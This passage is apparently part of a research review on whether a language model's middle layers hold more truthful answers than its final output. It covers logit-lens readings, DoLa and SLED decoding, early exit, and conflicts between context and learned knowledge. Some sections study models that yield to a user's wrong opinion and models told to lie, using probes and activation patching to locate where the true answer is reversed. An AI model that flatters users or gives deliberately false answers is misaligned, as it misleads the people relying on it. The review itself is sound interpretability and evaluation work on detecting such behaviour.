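The researchers then divided the written reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the measurement at each one. When the model gave in to the suggestion only after reasoning, $\Delta L$ began on the side of the original answer and moved to the other side as the text went on. Because this shift happened over the course of the text rather than between layers, reading an earlier layer at the final token wouldn't necessarily recover the original answer.

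These curves partly reflect how the researchers grouped the responses. This group contains only cases where the model resisted the suggestion when answering directly but gave in after reasoning, so one would expect the curve to start on one side of zero and end on the other. The group sizes are more informative. On questions with a right answer and a suggestion from the user, reasoning restored the original answer in 644 cases across the three models and led to the suggested answer in 184.

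A model that resists the suggestion may still abandon its original answer. When Llama reasoned before answering, it chose a third option in 31 to 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 5 percent when it answered directly. In sycophantic reasoning about questions with a right answer, the most common flaw was inconsistency. The argument supported a different answer, or none, and then the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggested one.

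### Told to lie

A model that lies on instruction is doing what the prompt asks, so its false answers are not evidence that it would deceive anyone of its own accord. They do give researchers a case in which the model can easily produce the right answer and outputs the wrong one. Suppose a prompt tells an 80-layer model to lie about whether Paris is in France. A lens could show either of these invented patterns:

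| After layer | Slow rise: "True" | Slow rise: "False" | Displacement: "True" | Displacement: "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 2% | 3% | 40% | 5% |
| 60 | 3% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| 80 | 3% | 95% | 3% | 95% |

A middle layer gives the right answer only under displacement. In the other pattern, "False" emerges late, but "True" is never the leading answer.

In small chat models, the lens tends to settle on a false completion later and less sharply than on a true one, but this alone isn't evidence of displacement. A sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is has one true ending and many false ones, so a model told to lie may divide its probability among Rome, London and Berlin, with none standing out until the later layers. Questions with only two possible answers avoid this problem.

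*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on such questions, using simple statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with high confidence. With the best prompts, the larger model was right more than 95 percent of the time when asked to be honest and less than 5 percent of the time when asked to lie.

When the researchers first tried to get the model to lie consistently, the answer format distorted the results. The lying model often wrote a few filler words before "True" but gave "False" straight away, so it seemed to favour "False" for every statement when they compared only the first token's scores. They solved this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, with words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely".

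They then trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to detect whether a statement was true. Through about layer 23 of 80, many probes trained on honest prompts also worked on lying prompts, with accuracies as high as 90 percent. In later layers, many probes' accuracy on lying prompts fell as low as 10 percent.

The information was still there despite the low score, since reversing every prediction would make the probe 90 percent accurate. The simplest explanation is that the early probes picked up whether the statement was true, while the later ones picked up whether the next word would be "True". The two always match in an honest run, so a probe can learn either, but they are opposites in a lying run.

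Activation patching located the switch at a similar depth. Copying attention outputs from an honest run into a lying one at layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. On one set of science facts, copying the outputs of only 46 attention heads from those layers raised accuracy to 83 percent. The researchers had chosen the heads using 50 statements from that set, so the results on other topics are a better test. With the same prompts, accuracy was 64 to 72 percent for statements about cities, companies and animals, but only 40 percent for inventions and 46 percent for chemical elements.

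This is good evidence that the model computes whether a statement is true and then reverses the result, but it doesn't show that a lens would rank "True" above "False" at any layer. The reversal happens about a quarter of the way through the model, and answer words often become readable only in the second half. The model may represent a statement as true and reverse that representation before it begins to form the word "False". In that case, a probe would find the right answer in the early layers, but a lens would show only the wrong answer gradually becoming more likely.

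### When the image contradicts expectations

Vision-language models sometimes describe what is usual instead of what the image shows. If asked what is on a pirate's shoulder, a model may answer "a parrot" when the image shows an eagle. In this case, the model's prior conflicts with the right answer, which comes from the input.

*Believing Is Seeing* tests early exit in three such models, each with 32 layers. Each yes/no question in its test set comes with two photographs that have opposite answers. A model's default answer, the one it gives without seeing an image, is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Accuracy was 69 to 77 percent on photographs where the default answer was right and 40 to 47 percent where it was wrong.

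The readout is the logit lens's margin between "yes" and "no" at layer 20, minus the median margin over all questions. The exit was used for the 90 percent of questions with the largest margins, and its accuracy compared with that of the full model on the same questions. A randomly drawn layer, which happened to be layer 10 for all three models, served as a control:

| Model | Layer 20 | Full model | Layer 10 | Layer 20's gain when image and default answer conflict |
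|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 58.2% | 57.8% | 50.4% | +6.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.7% | 58.5% | 49.9% | +1.6 points |
| BakLLaVA | 59.4% | 58.8% | 50.9% | +7.0 points |

Overall, layer 20 was about as accurate as the full model, and stopping at any layer from 18 to 26 worked about as well. For layer 18, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference from the full model all include zero. They run from −1.1 to +1.9 points for LLaVA-NeXT, −1.9 to +0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and −2.5 to +0.2 for BakLLaVA.

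The paper concludes from the gains on conflicting photographs that the last layers move these cases towards the prior, but it gives no confidence intervals for the gains. There were 1,200 conflicts per model. If the two readouts differed on 20 percent of them, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so the gains of around 7 points are probably real and the gain of 1.6 points could be chance.

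Overall accuracy hardly changed, so layer 20 was not more truthful in general. Its gains on photographs that conflicted with the default answer must have been offset by losses on photographs that agreed with it. If both kinds were equally common among the scored questions, the loss was about 6 points for LLaVA-NeXT and BakLLaVA.

Centring the margins could produce this whole pattern without any change in the late layers. It removes a general bias towards "yes" or "no" from the layer-20 readout, but the full model's ordinary answers still have that bias. On these photographs, the prior is mostly a bias of this kind. The size of the gains also fits this explanation. LLaVA-NeXT answers "yes" 33 percent of the time and BakLLaVA 66 percent, and both have large gains. LLaVA-1.5, at 52 percent, has almost no bias to remove and gains little.

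Before centring, LLaVA-NeXT's margins at layer 20 were also strongly shifted towards "no", so the shift was present before the last layers. A fair test would centre the final margins too.

### Late layers can also bring in the image

Another experiment in *Believing Is Seeing* uses images that contradict expectations, like the pirate with the eagle, to track at which layer information from the image reaches the last token, where the model answers. Turning an image grey removes some of its evidence and lowers the margin in favour of what it shows. The researchers copied hidden states at a given layer from a run on the grey image into a run on the original, either at the image tokens or at the last token. If the copied states reproduce the drop in the margin, the evidence was at those tokens at that layer.

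In LLaVA-1.5, copying at the last token reproduced 2 percent of the drop at layer 12, 44 percent at layer 20 and 72 percent at layer 24. In all 11 models tested, the last token became the more important of the two places between 53 and 74 percent of the way through the layers. A readout taken before that point misses much of what the image shows.

Attention heads, most of them after this point, then add the image's evidence to the answer. In seven of eight model designs, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image. On these images, some components in the late layers push towards the right answer, and stopping early would skip them. The paper also cites other work that found a shift from the prior towards the image in the middle to late layers.

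Harmful components can also be in early layers. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether an image contained an object that was missing from it but often appears in similar scenes. The models wrongly answered "yes" 13 to 16 percent of the time. The components most associated with these errors were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network. Weakening the outputs of such components reduced the errors by 40 to 76 percent on separate questions and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. An early exit would not remove the components in early layers.

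Liu and colleagues also found that when the model gets the answer wrong, components that normally support what the image shows instead push towards the missing object. They measured this by adding noise to the image and then restoring one component at a time to its state in the normal run. When the normal run ends in a wrong answer, restoring parts of it tends to bring that answer back, so the method itself produces some of this reversal.

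They checked the result by using the logit lens to measure how much each layer changed the margin between the right and wrong answers. In four of the five models, the difference between the two groups of layers shifted in the expected direction when the model was wrong. But a layer can push towards the wrong answer even if the right one never scored higher, and they don't report how often a middle layer gave the right answer.

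### Which way the late layers move

The late layers don't consistently favour either the prompt or what the model learned in training:

| Conflict | Source of the right answer | What the late layers favour |
|---|---|---|
| User's wrong opinion | Training | The prompt |
| Instruction to lie | Training | The prompt |
| Unexpected image | The prompt | The prior in one test, the image in another |

A layer that has incorporated little information from the prompt will therefore look more truthful when the prompt is wrong and less truthful when the prompt is right, so a user can't decide which answer to trust from the layer's depth alone.

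The sycophancy experiments test only wrong user opinions, so they don't measure the accuracy lost by ignoring right ones. Suppose a model is right 65 percent of the time when the user gives no opinion, 43 percent when the user's opinion is wrong and 85 percent when it is right. A middle layer that ignored opinions would stay at 65 percent, which is 22 points better than the full model when the user is wrong and 20 points worse when the user is right. If users were right more than about 52 percent of the time, the full model would be more accurate overall.

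## What decoding methods that combine layers show

Some methods use a model's early layers to make its answers more accurate without retraining. They change only the decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into the next token. The best-known of these methods are based on the assumption that facts get stronger with depth, and they treat the early layers as less factual. Their gains therefore don't by themselves show that early layers are more truthful than the output. However, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes a word problem in which many middle layers "actually predict" the right symbol and the final output is wrong.

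### How DoLa works

In *DoLa* ("decoding by contrasting layers"), Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that LLaMA-7B's predictions were still changing in the last few layers when the next token was part of a name or a date, but had settled by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the". They inferred that the later layers add factual knowledge and that subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one would emphasize that knowledge.

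For each new token, DoLa does the following:

1. It reads a range of early layers with the logit lens and selects the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one.
2. It subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, so a token $x$ scores $\log q_L(x) - \log q_M(x)$.
3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the final probability of the top token.

Step 1 measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m$:

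$$JSD(q_L, q_M) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_L \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_M \,\|\, m)$$

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. With invented probabilities and a vocabulary of four tokens, it works like this:

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Score (final minus layer 16) | DoLa's probability |
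|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 55% | 52% | 50% | −0.10 | 10% |
| Olympia | 5% | 25% | 40% | 2.08 | 87% |
| Tacoma | 40% | 23% | 9.9% | −1.40 | 3% |
| banana | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 4.61 | 0% |

The divergence from the final layer is 0.13 for layer 16 and 0.02 for layer 24, so DoLa selects layer 16. "Banana" has the highest score because its probability rose a hundredfold, but that probability is still below the 5 percent cut-off, so DoLa excludes it. Of the remaining tokens, "Olympia" has by far the highest score. DoLa therefore gives the correct answer, although every layer in the table ranks "Seattle" first.

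### Why the early layer doesn't have to be right

Subtracting an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's ranks the tokens by how much the later layers raised their logits. This helps when the later layers raise the right answer's logit most, as they do for Olympia, but it hurts in cases of overthinking, where they raise a wrong answer's logit more.

In the Canberra example from the beginning of this report, layer 3 had the right answer and the last layer switched to Sydney. DoLa would select layer 3, because its distribution is furthest from the final one, and subtract it. Sydney's probability would rise from 65 to 69 percent, and Canberra's would fall from 24 to 6 percent. So if middle layers were generally more truthful than the output, DoLa should make answers worse.

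An early layer can even help without holding any information about the answer. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and its final margin is the sum of a signal $s$, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a bias $b$ that depends only on how familiar the wording is. If $b$ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the final output is right 69 percent of the time. An early layer that contains only $b$ is right 50 percent of the time. But

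$$(s + b) - b = s$$

so subtracting the useless layer makes every answer right.

### DoLa's results

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA. For the multiple-choice questions, they chose the range of candidate layers on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged the written answers. Each cell shows the result without and with DoLa:

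| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Written answers judged truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

An appendix to the paper shows that the large MC2 gains depend heavily on scoring. For these multiple-choice questions only, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax that would normally follow the subtraction, because the results were better without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 is 52.2 instead of 63.8, so half of its 23-point gain comes from this choice.

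In the Olympia example, the softmax would subtract 2.2 from every token's score. Leaving out the softmax raises each token's score, which can favour longer answers, as Da Silva and colleagues found. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that DoLa's sharp distributions suit MC1, while flatter ones suit MC2 and MC3, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the metric.

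MC1 is much less sensitive to the softmax (31.9 with it and 32.2 without), and LLaMA-7B's gain of more than six points is too large to be due to chance. But in the larger models, MC1 changed by +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points, all of which could be due to chance.

The cut-off may also account for some of the gain. In these tests, a token below it scored −1000 instead of being ruled out. Log-probabilities rarely differ by more than a few dozen, so an answer's total would depend mainly on how many of its tokens fall below the cut-off, which the final layer alone determines. A run with the cut-off but no subtraction would show how much the early layer contributes.

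When the researchers subtracted only the word-embedding layer, which comes before the first transformer layer, LLaMA-7B still scored 31.6 on MC1 and 61.7 on MC2, nearly as high as with the full method. The hidden state at that layer represents only the last token of the text so far. It can't contain the answer because it hasn't yet received any information from the question.

The written answers are better evidence that DoLa helps. "No comment" counts as truthful, so the 33-billion-parameter model's score fell partly because it gave that answer less often with DoLa. If every "no comment" is excluded, the truthful share is 13 to 14 points higher with DoLa in all four models, rising from 39 to 53 percent in the 33-billion-parameter model. The shares with and without DoLa cover somewhat different questions, but the gain is consistent.

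The best layers to subtract also depend on the task. On TruthfulQA, they were always in the last part of the model, such as layers 16 to 31 of LLaMA-7B. On FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true continuation of a long paragraph from four options, they were always in the first part. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this is because TruthfulQA's short answers depend on a few factual tokens, while FACTOR's long sentences contain many ordinary words. Gains on FACTOR ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

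Fixing a single layer for the whole dataset was less stable. For LLaMA-65B on TruthfulQA, subtracting layer 36 worked best on one half of the questions and layer 72 on the other. Even a stable choice wouldn't identify a truthful layer, because the layer is chosen for how much subtracting it improves the answer.

### SLED adjusts the final scores

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) uses all the early layers and keeps the final layer's scores as the starting point. The paper assumes that the final layer is usually closer to the truth than any early one, although it describes the method as drawing on the model's "latent knowledge", which makes it sound as if the early layers held a better answer.

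One test of this assumption applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 200 true claims from FACTOR. In all three models, the final layer's predictions matched the true text better than those of every earlier layer. The lens probably makes early layers look worse than they are, and the result is an average over tokens rather than a count of right answers. Still, it is direct evidence against the claim that earlier layers are more truthful on average on ordinary text.

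SLED estimates the right token from the direction in which the scores change between an early layer and the last. If token $i$ were right, training would raise its score and lower the others, moving the scores at layer $n$ opposite to $p^{(n)} - e_i$. Here $p^{(n)}$ is the layer's distribution and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for token $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The method measures how closely the actual change matches that direction:

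$$c_i^{(n)} = \max\big(\cos(z^{(n)} - z^{(L)},\; p^{(n)} - e_i),\; 0\big)^2$$

where $z^{(n)}$ and $z^{(L)}$ are the logits at layer $n$ and the last layer. It then adds up the results over all early layers and scales them so that they sum to one over the most likely tokens:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_n c_i^{(n)}}{\sum_n \sum_j c_j^{(n)}}$$

Finally, it moves the final logits a limited distance towards this estimate:

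$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i^{(L)} - \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,(p_i^{(L)} - m_i)$$

The rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature. All but the few most likely tokens get a very low score.

One of the paper's examples is the capital of British Columbia, which is Victoria, although Vancouver is better known. Suppose the final layer gives Vancouver 50 percent and Victoria 40 percent, while the estimates $m_i$ are 20 percent for Vancouver and 70 percent for Victoria. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, Vancouver's logit falls by 0.6 and Victoria's rises by 0.6. This moves Victoria's logit from 0.22 below Vancouver's to 0.98 above it.

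A token can have a high $m_i$ without ever being the top token at an early layer, because the estimate depends on how the scores changed. This affects how to interpret the word problem on Google's blog. For a similar problem, the SLED paper labels the early layers with the top token of each layer's estimate, rather than of the layer's own prediction, and most of those labels are the right symbol.

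SLED raised MC1 by 0.5 to 3.8 points in all 14 models in the paper's main comparisons. Its gains on FACTOR were 2.1 to 9.1 points. A consistent gain across so many models is unlikely to be due to chance, though many of the individual MC1 gains are small enough that chance could explain them.

Other methods also treat a token's rise across the layers as a sign of truth. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to each token's logits from lower to higher layers and report gains of up to 4.9 percent on TruthfulQA. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how a token's probability grows with depth, because a single contrast layer doesn't suit every token. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, criticise earlier methods for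 assuming that the final layer is the most reliable. But their own method extends the trend beyond that layer, as if the model had more layers.

### Tests on newer models

DoLa's gains mostly disappear when other researchers test it on newer models:

| Model | Tested by | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 33.8 → 33.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 44.8 → 38.4 | 70.3 → 68.7 |
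| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yu and colleagues | 38.6 → 38.7 | 58.6 → 56.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yu and colleagues | 31.0 → 33.2 | 52.1 → 51.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Yu and colleagues | 47.1 → 44.3 | 65.1 → 63.6 |

In Zhang and colleagues' full comparison, DoLa lowered MC1 for 13 of 14 models. They let DoLa choose among all the early layers, although they note that it does better with a smaller range. They report an MC2 of 59.4 for the unmodified Llama-2-7B, while the DoLa paper reports 40.6 for LLaMA-7B. Llama 2 is a better model, but such a large difference suggests that the two papers may have scored their baselines differently.

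Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, tested DoLa with the better of two layer ranges for each benchmark and found a likely reason for its failure. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the early-layer distributions that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. An even distribution over the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.76$. Subtracting an even distribution adds the same constant to every token's score, so their order doesn't change.

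The rule for choosing the layer also stopped working as intended. On TruthfulQA, it always chose the earliest layer available, which was layer 16 when it could use the upper half of the model and layer 0 when it could use the lower half. A better lens might reveal useful information in these layers, but DoLa cannot access that information.

Yu and colleagues replaced the early layer with a copy of the model that lacked the layers whose removal hurt the MC1 score most. They then subtracted the copy's log-probabilities from the full model's. Although they had built the copy to be less truthful than the full model, subtracting it raised the MC1 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.6 to 42.8.

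Both groups were comparing DoLa with their own methods, so they had a reason to make it look worse. They also tested no models newer than 2024. Rashtchian and Juan, who both worked on SLED, report that it improves accuracy in Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, which are from 2025. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that getting the method to run on newer models took help from the SLED team and new settings for each model. None of this work independently tests a model from 2025 or 2026.

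### Disagreement among the middle layers

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use the middle layers in another way. They assume that if a model recalls a fact successfully, its hidden states stay fairly stable through the middle third of the layers. When several next tokens are plausible, the model continues each of them into a short span of text. The method then averages the hidden states over each span and measures how much they change from one middle layer to the next:

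$$D(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=a}^{b-1} \big(1 - \cos(H_{S,j},\, H_{S,j+1})\big)$$

where $H_{S,j}$ is the average for span $S$ at layer $j$, $a$ and $b$ are the first and last middle layers, and $N$ is the number of middle layers. The basic version picks the span with the highest value of $\log p(S) - \alpha D(S)$. Suppose two spans have log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3 and disagreement scores of 0.30 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 2$, their totals are −2.6 and −2.5, so the method picks the second span, although the model finds it less likely.

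A refined version increases the penalty for unlikely spans. On written TruthfulQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 12.4 points higher than ordinary decoding's and 1.6 points higher than the strongest competing method's.

The full model proposes all the spans. The method never reads an answer from a middle layer and uses those layers only to flag spans that may be wrong. A second version of the disagreement score compares each middle layer with the final one and penalises spans on which they differ. This penalty would make little sense if the middle layers were more truthful. The method can miss misconceptions that the model has learned well, because the model may process them as stably as facts.

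### More layers also mean more signals

In *LLM Microscope*, lens readings from the inner layers predicted correctness better than those from the final layer, but the inner layers also provided far more features. Each layer provides seven: the entropy of its distribution, the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model generated, and four indicators of whether that token was among the most likely. In a 32-layer model, that makes 217 features per token from the inner layers and seven from the final layer.

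At the final layer, even fewer than seven values may vary between questions. If the model always generates its most likely token, that token always has rank 1 there and passes all four indicators, so only the entropy and the log-probability would vary.

The paper's other results don't show an advantage for the inner layers. The entropy and the log-probability from the final layer were the most important features in every model. Classifiers trained on the lens features of a single layer did about as well with early layers as with later ones, while classifiers that used the hidden states directly improved with depth.

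The larger number of features could explain the advantage even if every layer were equally informative. Suppose ten layers each give a signal with an AUC of 0.70, the signals are normally distributed, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an AUC of 0.76 because some of their errors cancel. This would be a real improvement, since the researchers tested the classifiers on separate questions. But using any one of those ten layers in place of the final layer would still give an AUC of only 0.70.

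## Whether a correct middle layer shows knowledge or a prior

Suppose a middle layer gives the right answer, the final output is wrong, and neither the scoring rule nor the choice of layer accounts for the difference. It is tempting to say that the model knew the answer, but there are three ways this could happen:

1. Override: the model has taken in the context and still holds the right answer, and later layers replace it.
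2. Late context: little of the misleading context has reached this layer, so it gives the answer the model would give without it.
3. Lens error: the lens favours the right answer for reasons unrelated to the question, or the match is luck.

A prior is also a kind of knowledge, since the model learned it in training. But if the middle layer's correct answer is only a prior, anyone could get the same answer by deleting the misleading context and running the whole model. The layer would be more useful if it had already used the context and later layers then overrode its answer, because it could also be right when the answer depends on the context.

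The strongest evidence for override comes from GPT-J, where removing five attention heads closed 39 percent of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples. Llama-3.2-1B provides the strongest evidence for lens error, because its middle layers scored almost 100 percent on a test in which "dog" was always the right answer.

The best case for late context comes from *Racing Thoughts* (2024), which measured how strongly later tokens attend to the subject of a question at each layer. This attention peaked in the middle layers, and the model's eventual yes or no became identifiable with the logit lens around layer 20. The paper argues that the question's tokens take in the context in the middle layers and that the model then commits to an answer. A readout from before those layers would have to rely on the prior, but it might also be mostly noise, since the lens didn't show the eventual answer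 that early.

The explanations make different predictions about the middle layer:

| | Context wrong, prior right | Context right, prior wrong | Effect of removing the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Right | Right | Can change the layer's answer |
| Late context | Right | Wrong | None |
| Lens error | Depends on the lens | Depends on the lens | Little or none |

A real model could be a mixture, with override on some questions and late context on others.

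### Comparing the layer with the zero-shot answer

If a layer hasn't absorbed the context, it shouldn't do better than the full model answering the bare question. Beating this zero-shot baseline therefore counts against late context, because the layer has probably gained something from the prompt, although that could be as little as the answer format. Matching the baseline is consistent with late context but doesn't confirm it, because it also fits override. A model that holds the right answer despite a misleading context would usually have given it without that context.

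Wynn and colleagues built the zero-shot baseline into an early-exit system. The system stops at the first layer where the leading answer's probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the system discards the context and uses the full model's answer to the bare question. The loss for each question is

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context}) - \ell(\text{zero-shot answer})$$

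where, for a classification task, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result is +1 if the context spoiled a right answer, −1 if it corrected a wrong one and 0 otherwise. Earlier work compared the early answer with the full model's answer to the same prompt. That comparison can't reveal a harmful context, because the context affects both answers.

They then use calibration data to choose a $\lambda$ that keeps the average loss below a limit $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The statistical method requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier systems met this requirement by setting negative losses to zero, which ignores every case where the context helped. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the limit together:

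$$\ell' = \frac{\ell_c + 1}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon + 1}{2}$$

For example, with a limit of 0.05, the rescaled limit is 0.525, and a question on which the context made no difference counts as 0.5. At this limit, the system ran 53 percent fewer layers on average in the classification tasks than when negative losses were set to zero.

The classification tests covered eight datasets and four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which had extra training for early exit. With the original labels, zero-shot answers were often at least as good as answers given after correct examples. The models seemed to have memorised the datasets, so the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone". The average loss stayed within the limit for every model and task, whether 5 or 90 percent of the examples were wrong.

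Models could exit early only in the last half of their layers, so a 32-layer model could stop at layer 16 at the earliest. Earlier layers were often highly confident in wrong answers, and a rule based on confidence would have accepted those answers. Any advantage early exit has here doesn't extend to early layers in general.

Keeping the average loss within the limit also doesn't mean that the early answers are more accurate than the zero-shot ones. Suppose half the contexts are helpful and raise accuracy by 15 points, while the other half are harmful and lower it by 20. The average loss is 0.025, well within a limit of 0.05, despite the 20-point drop on harmful contexts. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the mixture and not the harmful contexts alone. A system that always fell back on the zero-shot answer would also satisfy the guarantee.

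The paper's most direct comparison uses T5-Large, an older encoder-decoder model, on SQuAD v2.0, a reading test in which some passages contain the answer and others contain only a plausible wrong one. The system fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0 percent of questions with misleading passages and 0.9 percent of those with helpful ones. When it did so for questions with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better than the early exit 71 percent of the time.

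On those questions, ignoring the passage worked better than reading an intermediate layer. But they are a small and unusual group, since no layer's confidence was high enough to produce an answer, and the result doesn't show which method works better for the other 97 percent of misleading passages. The dataset has no reference answers for these questions, so the researchers scored responses against answers that GPT-5 generated.

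Wynn and colleagues conclude that when a prompt contains wrong examples, exiting early or ignoring the context is better than using the final output. This conclusion does not establish which of the two is better. Halawi and colleagues plotted a curve for prompts with no examples alongside their other curves but left it out of their table of averages.

### Whether the context has already had an effect

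GPT-J's accuracy at layer 16 is 16 points lower with permuted examples than with correct ones, which is more than half of the full model's 28-point drop. The examples therefore already affect layer 16, though less than they affect the output. This rules out the pure form of the late-context explanation, under which layer 16 would score the same whether the examples were right or wrong.

A weaker version survives, in which the layer has absorbed part of the context. Suppose layer 16's accuracy is a blend of the accuracy without examples, $p$, and the full model's accuracy with them:

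$$a_{16} = (1-w)\,p + w\,a_{\text{full}}$$

The correct and permuted examples each give one equation, and solving them gives $w \approx 0.58$ and $p \approx 62$ percent. So if GPT-J scores about 62 percent without examples, partial absorption could explain both of layer 16's scores. If it scores only 50 percent, the blend predicts scores about five points too low for both kinds of prompt, and something else must be raising the layer's scores.

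A score of 62 percent would mean that 40 correct examples add less than four points, which seems low for a model of that age. The memorised datasets in Wynn and colleagues' tests make such a small gain a little more plausible, although their models were newer. The blend is a rough approximation, since accuracy may not change linearly as a model absorbs the context.

Pythia-6.9B fits late context much better, because the layer that Halawi and colleagues chose for it comes before its critical layer.

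Under both the override and late-context explanations, one answer forms first and another then replaces it. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found signs of a different sequence in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts containing a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, and then an instruction to either follow the claim or ignore it.

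They copied attention outputs between runs that differed only in this instruction. Copying them at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between "London" and "Paris", yet "London" had a low probability until after layer 24. They read the layers by inserting each hidden state into a separate prompt that makes the model describe it, a method they consider better than either standard lens. They suggest that the model first selects which source to use, then retrieves the answer from that source at layer 24. If so, the model needn't have retrieved "Paris" before it outputs "London".

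They also found a single direction $u$ at layer 16 that controls the choice. With $u$ scaled to length 1, they replaced the hidden state $h$ by

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

and set $c$ to 6 to make the model follow the claim or to −6 to make it ignore the claim. Without any instruction in the prompt, this produced both answers correctly for 83 percent of the questions, compared with 95 percent when the prompt contained the instruction. The same direction also worked in the version without fine-tuning, where it reached 73 percent.

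This is better evidence of latent knowledge than a correct lens readout. Changing one number makes the model output "Paris", so it must still have access to that answer while the prompt leads it to "London". But the direction selects a source and doesn't indicate which source is true. The method also works best when the model can copy the answer from the context.

### When the context is right and the prior is wrong

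An updated fact would separate the explanations most clearly. Suppose a passage names a company's new chief executive, but the model learned the old one's name in training. If the late-context explanation is right, a middle layer should give the old name, whereas if the override explanation is right, it could already give the new one.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". If the first sentence counts as a new definition, "Google" is the right answer. The model's final output favored the word from the prompt over the remembered fact in 96 percent of cases. In logit lens readouts, both words' scores started low and rose steadily. "Google" moved ahead after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and its lead kept growing.

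If the context took effect only in late layers, there should be an earlier stage in which "Apple" leads, but Ortu and colleagues describe none. Averages could hide such a stage on individual prompts, and the lens is unreliable in early layers. The prompt also makes copying unusually easy because it repeats the sentence word for word.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts that GPT-2 completes with the true fact when there is no redefinition, but just 5,179 of the 10,000 met this condition. On the others, the model's prior wasn't the fact. The main findings held once Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts correctly.

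Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, markedly lowered the score of the word from the context. The early lead of "Google" may therefore come partly from copying. A passage that states a fact in different words could take longer to affect the answer.

In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) report what looks like the opposite of late context. They took 500 real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, each with a passage that gave the right answer but conflicted with what the model had learned. In 282 cases, the right answer ranked first in the whole vocabulary at some layer and then dropped. It lost first place in the middle of the model in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128. They attribute this to multilayer perceptrons in late layers that overwrite the evidence from the passage with learned facts.

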